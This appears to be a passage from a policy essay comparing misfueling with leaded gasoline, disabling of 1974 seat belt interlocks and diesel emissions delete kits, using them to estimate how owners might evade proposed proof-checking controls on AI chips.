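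One plausible reason is that a ruined converter mattered less to the owner of an old car that was worth little and would soon be scrapped. Owners who had already used enough leaded fuel to ruin the converter also had nothing left to protect by buying unleaded. If owners of proof-checking hardware behave similarly, tampering might be rare in the first years of a mandate and become more common as devices lose their warranties and resale value.

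Some areas had inspection programs that tested each car's exhaust and required repairs if the car failed. In 1982, the misfueling rate was 6.2% in these areas and 15.1% elsewhere. This difference may exaggerate the effect of inspection, because governments set up the programs where the air was dirty, and drivers there may have differed in other ways. The difference shrank in 1983, when misfueling increased in the inspected areas.

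Most misfuelers faced little legal risk. Federal law forbade gas stations to put leaded fuel in a car that required unleaded, but it didn't apply to owners who did so themselves. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs, concluded in *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) that active federal enforcement against tampering would take a large staff and was probably impractical. In 1984, Cannon said the EPA had about 750 tampering and fuel-switching cases under investigation.

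By 1985, jurisdictions in 40 states had laws that punished owners for tampering, but only about 11 million vehicles were subject to both these laws and emissions inspections. In Maryland, inspectors looked for tampering whenever a car changed hands, and police could also cite owners. A cited owner had to pay a fine and replace the damaged controls, and a converter could cost $300. Ignoring the fine, a driver who saved $40 a year would break even at a 13% annual chance of having to pay that $300.

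Schwartz and colleagues calculated that extending inspections to the other 100 million or so vehicles would cost about $650 million a year, at $6.50 each. That was more than the estimated cost of removing most of the lead from leaded gasoline, and inspectors would still miss many misfuelers. The EPA instead cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded fuel to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. This would make leaded gasoline more expensive to produce, and the agency hoped that leaded's price advantage over unleaded would disappear. The gap closed slowly and was still five cents in 1988.

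### How much of it was price?

The EPA Journal calls economics the chief reason for misfueling. It also mentions drivers who were convinced that lead improved performance, even in newer cars. These drivers thought unleaded fuel made their cars perform worse, so the case does not isolate the effect of price.

The Department of Energy examined six studies of misfueling and considered three reliable enough to use, one by General Motors and two by or for the EPA. In all three, misfueling depended to some extent on the price gap between leaded and unleaded gasoline. The department estimated how much misfueling the gap added to a base level that had other causes, so closing the gap would not have ended the practice.

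The department needed these estimates because it wanted to lift federal price controls on gasoline. It forecast that the price gap between leaded and unleaded would stay at four to six cents under controls but could reach seven to nine cents without them. It estimated that the extra misfueling would delay the most polluted cities in meeting air-quality standards by about two weeks for oxidants and a month for carbon monoxide. The department considered this delay insignificant, but the EPA and others opposed decontrol because they expected more drivers to switch to leaded.

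Kobrin (1981) argued in *Fuel switching, gasoline price controls, and the leaded-unleaded gasoline price differential* that price controls caused misfueling. Suppose unleaded would sell for $1.30 in a free market but the legal ceiling is $1.25. Drivers then want more unleaded than refiners will supply. Some who can't get it buy leaded, the nearest substitute, even though the gap between the posted prices of leaded and unleaded is small. Lifting the ceiling widens that gap but ends the shortage, and Kobrin concluded that misfueling would fall.

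The government removed the remaining controls in 1981, and by 1982 the price gap had reached eight cents. The EPA's rates of 13.5% to 15.5% all date from after decontrol, so they can't show who was right. But Kobrin's argument applies to any control that makes the approved product scarce. If certified chips had a year-long waiting list, some buyers would look for uncertified ones even at the same price.

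Borenstein's *Price Incentives for Fuel Switching* (1993) used data from 48 states between 1980 and 1989 to estimate how the price gap between leaded and unleaded gasoline affected how quickly drivers abandoned leaded fuel. It estimated that an additional five-cent tax on leaded fuel might have sped up its disappearance by two years, and that a ten-cent tax might have almost eliminated it by 1987, when it still made up more than 20% of the gasoline supply. Leaded fuel was disappearing everywhere as old cars wore out, so comparing states is more informative than following the national total.

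If stations had passed on the full tax, a ten-cent tax would have made leaded gasoline more expensive than unleaded in every year of the decade, while a five-cent tax would have left it up to three cents cheaper. On these estimates, even a partial reduction in the price gap would have mattered.

Borenstein measured all use of leaded fuel, including its lawful use in older cars. The EPA Journal's figures for 1985 allow a rough split. Leaded fuel made up over 40% of gasoline sales, and 16% of drivers who should have bought unleaded used leaded. If every vehicle burned the same amount and nobody entitled to leaded bought unleaded, misfuelers accounted for about 11% of all gasoline, or less than a third of leaded sales. A tax could therefore have worked mainly by persuading lawful users to switch fuels. Borenstein's results are good evidence that drivers respond to a few cents a gallon, but they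 don't show how many misfuelers would have stopped.

### Drivers who paid more for lead

In Europe, taxes made leaded gasoline more expensive than unleaded. *The Phase-Out of Leaded Gasoline in the EU* (Löfgren and Hammar, 1999) covers nine countries between 1985 and 1997. Leaded always cost more in those countries, by an average of 4.6 US cents a liter, or about 17 cents a gallon. The price difference helped phase out leaded fuel, but many drivers continued to buy it.

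These drivers mostly owned cars without converters and could legally use either fuel. Some had engines with soft valve seats, the surfaces that the valves close against, and had heard that the seats would wear out without lead. They were advised to buy leaded gasoline at least every third to sixth fill. But Löfgren and Hammar argue that all cars could use unleaded with no significant difference in expected maintenance costs, and they attribute the continued purchases of leaded gasoline to a lack of reliable information.

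If that explanation is right, a mistaken belief about function outweighed a price gap twice as large as the one that tempted American misfuelers. Habit could have had the same effect, and national sales totals can't separate the two. Still, the European case suggests that subsidizing certified chips may not be enough. If owners believed that a proof check made their chips unreliable, some might pay extra for uncertified ones even if the belief was false.

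### Legal fuel at the same station

American misfueling shows that a price penalty can create demand even among people who don't object to the rule. A converter didn't stop anyone from driving where they wanted, and there is little sign that 15 million vehicles ran on leaded fuel as a protest. Small savings were enough when drivers could see and collect them at every fill. The nearest equivalent for proof-checking hardware would be a running cost, such as a fee for each certificate or a higher electricity bill. An owner pays a higher purchase price only once and may soon stop thinking about it.

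About 85% of drivers still bought the more expensive unleaded gasoline, although evasion was easy and punishment unlikely. In the simplest version of the decision rule, by contrast, everyone who faces the same price gap and risks makes the same choice. Some drivers may have known about the repair bills, and others may have worried about their converters or felt bound by the label on the fuel cap. The surveys counted vehicles and didn't record the owners' reasons.

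The misfueling rate is a poor predictor of demand for uncertified hardware, mainly because leaded fuel was so easy to get. It was legal, and drivers could buy it at the station where they bought unleaded. They didn't need a smuggler or a forged certificate, or even the parts and software that diesel owners now use to remove emissions controls. They could also try leaded once and save about a dollar. Someone who wanted an uncertified chip under a strict mandate would have to find a secret seller, pay whatever that seller charged and risk getting a faulty product. Under those conditions, a 7% price gap would probably lead far fewer than 15% of owners to buy one.

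Uncertified devices could be much easier to get if the mandate still allowed some to be sold legally. Gas stations kept selling leaded fuel because it was still allowed in older cars, and some drivers of cars built for unleaded bought it from the same pumps. If the law exempts consumer GPUs, as Aarne and Petrie expect, a company required to buy certified chips could order exempt ones from an ordinary shop.

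## Trials and street observation: cars that would not start without seat belts

A device called a starter interlock kept most new American cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Many owners complained about it, and many disconnected it. In October 1974, Congress barred the government from requiring it.

Drivers who put leaded gasoline in cars built for unleaded saved a few cents a gallon, but owners who disconnected the seat belt interlock saved no money, because they already had the car and wearing a belt is free. Price cannot explain the tampering, so the interlock is a good test of the functionality penalty. Like a derate, which cuts a diesel truck's power when its emissions system is faulty, the interlock withheld the machine's main function until the owner met a condition.

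### From a buzzer to an interlock

*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports that before the 1972 model year, only about a fifth of people in cars with lap belts wore them, and one in twenty wore an available shoulder belt. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) preferred air bags and other equipment that protects people automatically. From January 1972, it let carmakers choose between such equipment and a warning light with a buzzer. Nearly all chose the light and buzzer. The buzzer sounded for at least a minute if someone put the car in gear without a belt on.

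Drivers could easily silence the buzzer by pulling the belt out and knotting it, or by buckling it once and tucking it behind the seat, because the sensor registered both as a worn belt. Once it was clear that air bags would be late, NHTSA required the interlock as a stopgap from August 15, 1973.

The interlock used a seat sensor and a circuit that checked the order of events. The driver had to sit down, then latch the belt or pull it out more than four inches, and only then turn the key. The car would not start if the belt had been fastened before anyone sat down, so knotting the belt or leaving it permanently buckled no longer worked. But the circuit could not detect whether the belt was around the driver, so some drivers buckled it behind their backs or hooked it over the door handle. Others unplugged the seat sensor.

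### The trial in rental cars

NHTSA did little testing before it imposed the rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of seat belt technology, found only one earlier study funded by the agency that compared interlocks with reminders. *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) describes that trial, which used rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, between September 1972 and January 1973. The researchers fitted the cars with four systems in turn. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each pull on the belt, and interviewers questioned renters when they returned the cars.

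| System | Renters interviewed | Trips with a belt | Would disconnect it in their own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 152 | 23% | Not asked |
| Light and buzzer | 300 | 51% | 30% |
| Light, buzzer and check of the order of events | 287 | 49% | 34% |
| The same, plus starter interlock | 94 | 56% | 33% |

All three devices raised belt use well above 23%, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. The trial therefore gave no good evidence that blocking the starter worked better than a buzzer. However, only 7% of renters with the simple buzzer said they wore a shoulder belt on most short trips, compared with 78% of those with the interlock. Most of that difference probably came from a new one-piece belt, which joined the shoulder and lap straps, because the figure was 63% in cars with that belt but no interlock.

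A rate of 56% is low for a car that was not supposed to start without seat belts fastened. The counters had faults, but 12% of renters with the interlock said they almost never wore a lap belt on short trips. Cohen and Brown suspected that a hard core of people could not be persuaded to wear belts.

### Counts on the street

Once the interlock cars were on the road, Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared belt use in different model years at 138 sites in and around six cities. The Transportation Research Board reports that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. Among 1972 cars, the buzzer made almost no difference (25% with it, 23% without).

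An opponent of the interlock credited the Institute with finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 cars had bypassed the device. That claim is second-hand and probably a misreading of Robertson's count, in which 41% of those drivers wore no belt. The two measures differ because some unbelted drivers had interlocks that didn't work, and some people who disconnected theirs still wore a belt.

The largest counts come from 19 metropolitan areas, where observers stood at intersections and looked into stopped cars. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, put 1974 belt use at about 67% in cars with the interlock and 28% in 1973 cars. The 67% is roughly the average for February to October, and belt use in the interlock cars fell steeply over those months.

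| Month | 1974 cars, any belt | 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belts | 1973 cars, any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 76% | 64% | 27% |
| June 1974 | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| October 1974 | 51% | 41% | 28% |
| February 1975 | 48% | 38% | 22% |
| June 1975 | 43% | 35% | 20% |

The 1974 cars' lead over the 1973 cars in belt use shrank from 49 percentage points to 23 in sixteen months, and then seems to have shrunk further. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (Robertson, 1976) found that in February and March 1976 about two-thirds of drivers in 1974 to 1976 cars wore no belt, compared with more than three-quarters in older cars. Those observations covered only four metropolitan areas, so they are not a direct continuation of the earlier series.

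The 1974 cars had the one-piece belt as well as the interlock, so the interlock accounted for only part of the original lead. The 1975 model year helps separate the two effects, because the law changed partway through it and carmakers sold similar belts with several different warning systems. In interviews, 50% of people whose 1975 cars came with an interlock said they wore a belt, compared with 24% of those whose cars came with no working warning. This gap may overstate the interlock's effect, because some buyers who disliked belts could have asked the dealer to disconnect everything. Still, it suggests that the interlock raised belt use much more than the new belt did.

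### What owners did to it

Westefeld and Phillips's team also telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third (33%) said that somebody had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13% said they got around it on at least some trips. The interlock was still connected but unwanted for 23% of drivers. Only 39% had a connected interlock and wanted to keep it connected.

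Under the decision rule, even a slight dislike of the belt should have been enough to make an owner disconnect the interlock, because the price gap was zero and the expected sanction was close to zero. Yet many owners who wanted to disconnect it had not. Eight percent of all drivers had never got around to it, 5% thought it too complicated and 4% worried about damaging the ignition. Only 2% mentioned the law. A small amount of effort can evidently deter owners who have only a mild grievance.

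Drivers' reasons for bypassing the interlock were also mostly practical. They most often cited inconvenience (12% of all drivers) and physical discomfort (12%), followed by short trips (11%). Another 6% wanted to start the engine for a special purpose, such as warming it up or moving the car in the driveway. Only 5% said they objected on principle, although 10% expressed a general dislike that may include some resentment.

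Richer households, which could most easily have paid for a better device, tampered more often. Forty percent of drivers with family incomes above $20,000 reported a disabled interlock, compared with 23% of those below $7,000. Westefeld and Phillips suggest that the richer drivers may have owned larger cars, in which people wore belts less often.

Tampering also increased with length of ownership, from 30% of interlocks disabled among people who had owned the car for up to six months to 40% among those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. Misfueling was also more common in older cars, but a large share of owners disabled the interlock almost at once.

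Even so, of 1,284 drivers who seldom or never wore a belt in an older car, 52% said they wore one in their interlock-equipped 1974 car. An interlock can therefore raise compliance sharply even when a third of owners disable it. That result is worthwhile for seat belts, because each belt protects its wearer whatever other drivers do. A mandate against catastrophic uses of AI would gain less from the same result if the third who disabled the restriction included someone with enough chips for a dangerous training run.

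### Renters and owners

Between December 1973 and March 1974, the same research team watched people return 1974 rental cars to airports in Miami, Chicago and Los Angeles. Of the drivers and front passengers they observed, 82% wore some kind of belt, and 54% wore the shoulder strap properly. Interviewers then questioned 8,699 people who were not wearing it properly. Of these, 1% had disconnected the interlock and 16% had got around it in other ways, mainly by buckling the belt behind their backs.

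If those people were typical of the 46% who wore the strap wrongly or not at all, about 0.5% of all the rental customers had disconnected the device and 7% had tricked it. Among drivers in the telephone survey, 33% had disconnected the device and 13% had tricked it.

| | Disconnected the interlock | Tricked it |
|---|---|---|
| Airport rental cars | About 0.5% | About 7% |
| Private cars | 33% | 13% |

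The rental figure may understate tampering, because 19% of those interviewed said the interlock was not working when they picked up the car. Earlier customers or rental staff could have disconnected some of these. But even if all of them had been tampered with, the total would be only about 9% of rentals. The age of the cars cannot explain the contrast with owned cars either, because 30% of owners who had had their cars for six months or less reported a disabled interlock.

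A borrower has good reasons not to tamper with the wiring, since the car belongs to someone else and a few days without the interlock are hardly worth the effort. Hooking the belt over the door handle takes a second and leaves no trace. A trial with borrowed devices can therefore reveal the tricks people use but miss nearly all the permanent tampering.

Belt use in such trials can also be misleadingly high. Cohen and Brown mention an earlier NHTSA test in which government employees drove government cars with interlocks and wore their belts 95% of the time. The most accurate forecast in the Fayetteville trial came from asking renters what they would do at home. A third said they would disconnect the interlock, and a third of the drivers in the later survey had a disabled interlock. Only about 90 people answered, so the match is partly luck, but their answers provided information that the counters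 in the trunk did not record.

Pilot projects for proof-checking hardware could mislead in the same way. If a government lent certified chips to laboratories for six months and found no tampering, it would have learned little about whether laboratories would tamper with chips they owned. In practice, however, tampering may be limited where customers rent computing time from a data center. They cannot touch the chip, and would have to find another provider or persuade the owner to alter it.

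### Congress removes the rule

Owners also succeeded in getting the interlock requirement repealed. Yale legal scholar Jerry Mashaw told Roos (*When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, 2020) that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired. The law of October 27, 1974 ended the requirement and barred NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Owners and dealers could then remove existing interlocks.

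The device annoyed drivers who wore their belts as well as those who did not. In the telephone survey, 59% of drivers had an unfavorable impression of it, as did 41% of those who usually wore both belts. Nearly one driver in five reported a malfunction, and 9% said the car would not start even after they had buckled up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also keep a car from starting, because the sensor mistook it for a person. Such failures impose a functionality penalty on owners who accept the rule. A proof checker that rejected many harmless programs could likewise lose the support of law-abiding owners.

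The number of owners also mattered. More than half had disabled the interlock or wanted to, and nearly all of them could vote. A restriction on large AI training runs would hamper far fewer people, so mass letter-writing seems less likely. A few large companies might still lobby effectively against it.

After the repeal, NHTSA required only a light and a buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. Hardly anyone disabled this warning, but its effect looks weak in Westefeld and Phillips's interviews about 1975 cars. The best results came from a system that carmakers had sold only briefly, which had a continuous light and buzzer and checked the order of events, but let the car start.

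| Warning system when the car was delivered | Still intact at the interview | Drivers who said they wore a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starter interlock | 52% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 80% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 96% | 33% |

Owners had owned the interlock cars for an average of 10.7 months and the cars with the continuous buzzer for 9.7 months, so age accounts for little of the difference. The systems were not randomly assigned, however, and disconnecting an interlock was legal by then. The comparison still suggests that a milder control can achieve more than a strict one if owners leave it on.

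The ban on requiring interlocks was still in the U.S. Code, under *Nonuse of Safety Belts*, in April 2026. Until 2012, the Code also barred carmakers from voluntarily using an interlock to meet a safety standard. After Congress lifted that restriction, BMW asked to use one that way, but NHTSA turned it down in 2013 and called for more research. General Motors offered an interlock on some 2015 models, which it sold only to fleets, so drivers usually had to put up with a device their employer had chosen.

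### A gentler interlock

The IIHS tested the General Motors system on people who did not always wear a seat belt. The system let the engine start but kept the car out of gear for up to 30 seconds unless the people in front had buckled up. Kidd, Singer and colleagues published the results in *The effect of a gearshift interlock on seat belt use by drivers* (2018), and The Day describes the results in some detail.

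The researchers recruited 32 drivers in Maryland who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a seat belt and admitted to sometimes driving without one. Each borrowed a Chevrolet Cruze with a repeating chime for a week. In the second week, half drove a Cruze with the interlock and the other half drove another with the chime. The drivers thought they were comparing trim levels and did not know that anyone was recording their belt use.

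Drivers who switched to the interlock increased their belt use from 85% of their travel to 89%. In the comparison group, belt use fell from 77% to 69%. The difference between these changes was 12 percentage points in the interlock group's favor, but two-thirds of it came from the decline in the comparison group. With 16 people in each group, a few careless drivers could have produced much of it.

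Six of the 16 drivers with the interlock got around it at least once by sitting on the belt, waiting for the 30 seconds to pass or unbuckling during the trip. None of these tricks alters the car, probably because the drivers had to return it after a week. The researchers estimated that the interlock would have raised belt use by 24%, rather than the 21% they first calculated, if nobody could have bypassed it. That estimate accounts only for the tricks they saw, not for changes an owner might make to the wiring over several years.

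The trial also included 16 people who said they always wore a belt. The interlock blocked all of them at first because they usually shifted into gear before buckling up. Even so, about 80% of all participants found the device acceptable. But in *Attitudes toward seat belt use and in-vehicle technologies for encouraging belt use*, a national telephone survey of 1,218 adults, only about half of those who always wore a belt supported interlocks, and support was lower among everyone else.

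A second experiment pointed to the same conclusion as the 1975 cars. Kidd and Singer (2019) report in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* that reminders lasting at least 90 seconds raised belt use among part-time wearers by 30% to 34% compared with an intermittent chime. An interlock that limited the car's speed raised it by about as much, whereas the gearshift interlock had raised it by only 16%. Kidd explained in IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* that many people forget to buckle up, and that an interlock doesn't always help with those who really dislike belts. Reminders would be less useful with restricted chips, because an owner who wants to run a forbidden program already knows the rule.

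## Sales and enforcement records: diesel emissions delete kits

A delete kit is a set of parts and software that removes a diesel vehicle's emissions controls and suppresses the resulting fault warnings. US law forbids anyone to make, sell or install one for a road vehicle. Federal investigators estimated from sales records that owners of diesel pickups alone used more than half a million kits between 2009 and 2019.

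Drivers in the 1970s could unplug a seat belt interlock themselves. Most owners who want to remove a modern diesel's emissions controls have to buy help, because the controls run on software. An owner of proof-checking hardware would probably be in the same position. The sellers' invoices also record people paying to get rid of a control, which the gasoline and seat belt surveys could not do.

### What the controls cost an owner

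Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog and fine particles. A modern truck sends some of its exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms, and a filter catches the soot. Most newer trucks also have selective catalytic reduction, which treats the remaining NOx with diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution that the owner has to keep buying. According to *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by EPA's enforcement staff, these controls have cut a new diesel pickup's NOx to about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s.

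The fluid is a running cost, as unleaded gasoline was. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), from eight environmental groups including Environmental Defense Fund and NRDC, puts its price at $3.50 a gallon and says that a gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), a draft analysis of proposed changes to the truck rules, assumes higher use, at roughly one gallon for every 19 gallons of diesel. The fluid therefore adds 7 to 18 cents to the cost of a gallon of diesel. That is about $105 to $270 a year for a pickup that burns 1,500 gallons, and $1,050 to $2,700 for a long-haul truck that burns 15,000.

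Owners also pay for repairs once the warranty ends. The table gives the agency's estimates of these costs over the life of four kinds of model year 2027 truck. The estimates are in 2024 dollars, with later costs discounted at 3% a year, and assume that emissions warranties stay as short as they are now.

| Truck | Fluid | Emissions repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light short-haul truck | $3,012 | $2,016 | $5,028 |
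| Heavy refuse truck | $9,944 | $3,885 | $13,829 |
| Heavy short-haul tractor-trailer | $20,430 | $11,750 | $32,180 |
| Heavy long-haul tractor-trailer | $45,238 | $28,712 | $73,950 |

Even the lightest of these vehicles is a size larger than a pickup. The repair figures are also averages. An owner whose catalyst fails soon after the warranty ends gets a large bill all at once and can't use the truck during the repair.

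Losing the use of a truck can matter more to its owner than the cost of maintaining its emissions system. An engine runs well without diesel exhaust fluid, so regulators required a derate, an automatic cut in power or speed, to encourage drivers to refill the tank. Under the older rule, according to School Transportation News, a vehicle slowed to 5 mph within four hours of running out. A truck with a full tank could also slow down this way if a sensor wrongly indicated a fault.

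In August 2025, the EPA asked makers to reprogram existing trucks to lose power more gradually after a diesel exhaust fluid (DEF) fault. Overdrive's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks* lists the steps for heavy trucks. The engine loses 15% of its torque after 650 miles or 10 hours with a fault, and 30% after 4,200 miles or 80 hours. After 8,400 miles or 160 hours, the truck is limited to 25 mph. A long-haul truck covers that distance in about a month, which should be long enough to find a repair shop.

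### What a delete kit gives back

A deleted truck needs no diesel exhaust fluid, has no filter to repair, and never derates over an emissions fault. EPA says some owners want to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customized vehicle. Because a delete kit removes both a price penalty and a functionality penalty, the two are hard to separate.

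Few sellers publish their prices, but *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that a business in one criminal case charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable monitoring software remotely. The business took in $4.3 million over two years, which implies at least 950 trucks if all the money came from this service.

For the owner of a long-haul truck, a $4,500 deletion would cost about 6% as much as fluid and repairs over the truck's life. The owner of the light truck would save only about $500 net over the vehicle's life, and less if the truck were already a few years old. A pickup owner who saved only on fluid would need at least 16 years to recover $4,500. Many pickup owners presumably paid less, expected an expensive repair, or wanted something besides savings.

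The software also stops the truck's diagnostic system from turning on a warning light and storing a fault code when an emissions part is missing, so an inspector who relies on those diagnostics finds nothing wrong. Looking under the truck or testing its exhaust could still reveal the deletion. A remote check on AI chips would fail in the same way if it relied on a status message that the owner's software could alter.

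### Counting trucks from invoices

EPA's 2020 report covers Class 2b and 3 diesel pickups, which weigh between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds fully loaded. Investigators had spent about five years collecting records from companies suspected of selling delete products. Enforcement staff used sales records from 26 companies to count "full deletes", in which an owner removes or disables all the emissions hardware.

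The staff counted one truck for each sale of delete software, because an owner can rarely remove the emissions hardware without new software, and sellers generally lock each copy to one vehicle's identification number. They used only one source of sales data for each product line to avoid counting a copy twice as it passed from maker to distributor to shop.

The sales figures cover 45 of the 57 known product lines. For 18 of these, the maker's own records gave total sales. For the other 27, the only records came from distributors, who might have sold only a fraction of the total. No sales data were available for the remaining 12 lines.

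The staff extrapolated from the distributors' records to get 205,000 of the trucks in the final estimate. They assumed that a distributor's records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other sellers they could find. If a distributor had sold 3,000 copies and the staff found only one or two other websites offering the product, they assumed 75% coverage and estimated 4,000 sales. Assuming 25% coverage would have raised that estimate to 12,000.

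This gave 352,109 confirmed deletions and 557,478 after extrapolation. Those counts are 9% and 15% of the about 3.8 million registered diesel pickups of this size from model year 2003 or later. The staff chose 2003 because older trucks probably had none of these controls to remove.

### Which way the count errs

These figures describe what EPA found at the companies it investigated. The agency says the figures are not an estimate of how common tampering is, and that it has no national estimate of the proportion of vehicles with disabled controls.

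The count is too low because it leaves out the 12 product lines without data and any sellers the investigators never found. Some companies also operated secretively and kept incomplete books. The count excludes owners who changed only the engine software, although the agency found in tests that this alone can triple a truck's NOx emissions.

Other choices make the estimate too high. Some buyers may never have installed the software, and a truck counts twice if its owner bought a second product. The staff divided by the 3.8 million trucks registered in 2016, but the sales run through 2019, so that total leaves out some deleted trucks. If 500,000 newer trucks had joined the fleet by 2019 and none had left, the higher estimate would fall from 15% to 13%. The total also leaves out trucks scrapped before 2016, so a truck deleted in 2010 and wrecked in 2014 is in the count of deletions but not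 in the registrations.

The extrapolation could be too high or too low, since nobody knew what share of sales the distributors made. The confirmed 9% looks closer to a minimum than to a midpoint, because sales by sellers without usable records probably outnumber unused copies and repeat purchases. This is a judgment about missing data, and only an inspection of randomly chosen trucks could settle it.

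The records also suggest that owners deleted trucks early, with about half of the deletions done by age three and more than 85% by age eight. The staff estimated age by subtracting the middle model year of the trucks a product fitted from the year of sale. For example, they treated a 2016 sale of software for 2008 to 2010 Fords as the deletion of a seven-year-old truck, so each estimate could easily be off by a year or more.

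In this respect, deletion resembles tampering with the seat belt interlock more than misfueling. An owner who deletes a truck's emissions controls early gets the benefits for longer. Some owners may also have waited only until the warranty expired. In EPA's 2026 analysis, trucks one size up typically reach the end of a 50,000-mile warranty at about age two.

### North Dakota and California

Eighteen of the enforcement cases included invoices with customers' locations. After removing sales to online retailers, the staff used more than 150,000 of these invoices to divide the national estimate among the states. North Dakota had the highest share of deleted trucks, at 25.6% of diesel pickups from 2003 or later, followed by Idaho at 24.4%. California had the lowest share, at 2.7%, followed by New Jersey at 9.1%.

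EPA does not explain the gap. Inspection is an obvious possible cause, because California requires regular smog checks of diesel pickups and North Dakota has no emissions inspections. The 1980s surveys also found less misfueling where cars faced inspection. But the two states differ in many other ways. For example, sellers may have refused orders from California because it is known for strict enforcement, which would reduce supply rather than demand.

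Californians might also have had kits sent to addresses in neighboring states, but this can't account for much of the gap. Even if every deletion attributed to Nevada, Arizona and Oregon really belonged to a Californian, California's share would be about 14%, still below the 16% average for the rest of the country.

Cold weather is another possible explanation. Carscoops' *Trump Pardons 9 Diesel Tuners For Deleting Emissions Controls* reports that supporters of an Alaskan mechanic say emissions systems become especially troublesome in extreme cold. This explanation fits North Dakota but not the rest of the table. Alaska's share (18.0%) and Minnesota's (15.9%) were lower than Alabama's (19.0%) and Kentucky's (21.8%).

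Inspection probably explains part of California's low figure. A stronger test would compare deletions before and after a state introduced or dropped inspections, or compare inspected and uninspected counties within one state.

### How a minority outweighed the fleet

The staff estimated that the deleted trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx and 5,400 tons of soot and other particles over the rest of their lives. It would take more than 9 million trucks with working controls, about two and a half times the number of such trucks on the road, to emit that much NOx. In tests, pickups with all their controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as before.

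The damage depended on what the owner removed. The last column of the table shows EPA's estimate of the compliant trucks "added" divided by the number of deleted trucks.

| Most advanced control on the original truck | Deleted trucks | Compliant trucks with the same extra NOx | Per deleted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and basic catalyst | 72,904 | 21,016 | 0.3 |
| Soot filter | 129,555 | 184,871 | 1.4 |
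| Soot filter and NOx-trapping catalyst | 150,954 | 2,623,886 | 17 |
| Soot filter and selective catalytic reduction | 204,066 | 6,889,968 | 34 |

Trucks with selective catalytic reduction made up 37% of the deletions but 71% of the equivalent trucks. Part of the reason is that these trucks emit very little when their controls are intact, so it takes more of them to equal a given amount of extra pollution. But they also accounted for 58% of the extra tons, which means that removing these more effective controls added more pollution per truck.

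Each deletion adds a fairly predictable amount of pollution, so regulators can accept a few more deletions in one place in exchange for fewer in another. They could not make that trade-off with uncertified AI hardware if a single owner could cause a catastrophe.

### Price or function?

The sales records do not show why people bought the products, but the types of truck rule out some explanations. Only the trucks with selective catalytic reduction used exhaust fluid. The other 353,000, 63% of the total, needed no fluid and could not derate for lack of it. If the staff assigned sales to the right trucks, neither the price of the fluid nor the derates tied to it can explain most of the deletions before 2020. Filter repairs, power and fuel economy remain possible motives. Fluid and derates may matter more today because the trucks without selective catalytic reduction are getting old.

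Tampering appeared to EPA to be especially common among pickups, even though fluid and repairs cost a long-haul operator many times what they cost a pickup owner. This suggests that saving money is not the only motive. It is weak evidence, however, because it reflects investigators' impressions, and because trucking companies have more to lose from getting caught and their trucks face more roadside inspections.

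The expected penalty for a private owner was small. In 2020, the maximum civil penalty for tampering with a vehicle was $4,819 for an individual and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer. The maximum penalty would deter an owner who stood to gain $1,000 from deletion only if the chance of receiving it were at least about 21%. Federal officials focused on makers, sellers, repair shops and commercial fleets rather than private owners. In the few years to late 2020, they resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices.

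Action against sellers can make kits more expensive and harder to find. But the enforcement staff identified 32 makers of delete software, which suggests that customers still had many other suppliers after one business closed. Unchecked AI chips would be harder to supply, because making an advanced chip takes one of the world's most complex factories, while copying software costs almost nothing. But if owners could disable a proof checker with software alone, the market might look much like the one for delete kits.

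### The federal retreat

Since January 2026, the Justice Department has stopped criminally prosecuting people who make, distribute or install these devices. In July, President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes, including mechanics, shop owners and diesel tuners. Carscoops reports that Trump described them as people punished for "fixing their car". One recipient's company was fined $10 million in 2024.

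The owner of the business that charged up to $4,500 per truck also received a pardon, according to Reichley. A court had sentenced the owner to four months in prison and a $25,000 fine, which was about 0.6% of the business's revenue over two years. Prison was the more serious threat, but prosecutors no longer seek it. Deletion remains illegal, and the government can still bring civil cases.

Truckers and parts makers say they needed clearer and more workable rules. The law bans a part if a "principal effect" is to defeat an emissions control and the seller "knows or should know" that customers will use it that way. A company that sells software for extra power might reasonably wonder whether the ban covers its product.

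Health groups object to the extra pollution. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told Reichley that standards are only as good as their enforcement. She cited a 2020 study in which medium and heavy trucks made up 6% of vehicles but produced 59% of the NOx from road traffic. Will Humble, who directs the Arizona Public Health Association, expects little long-term harm unless the next president continues the policy, because the regulations themselves have not changed.

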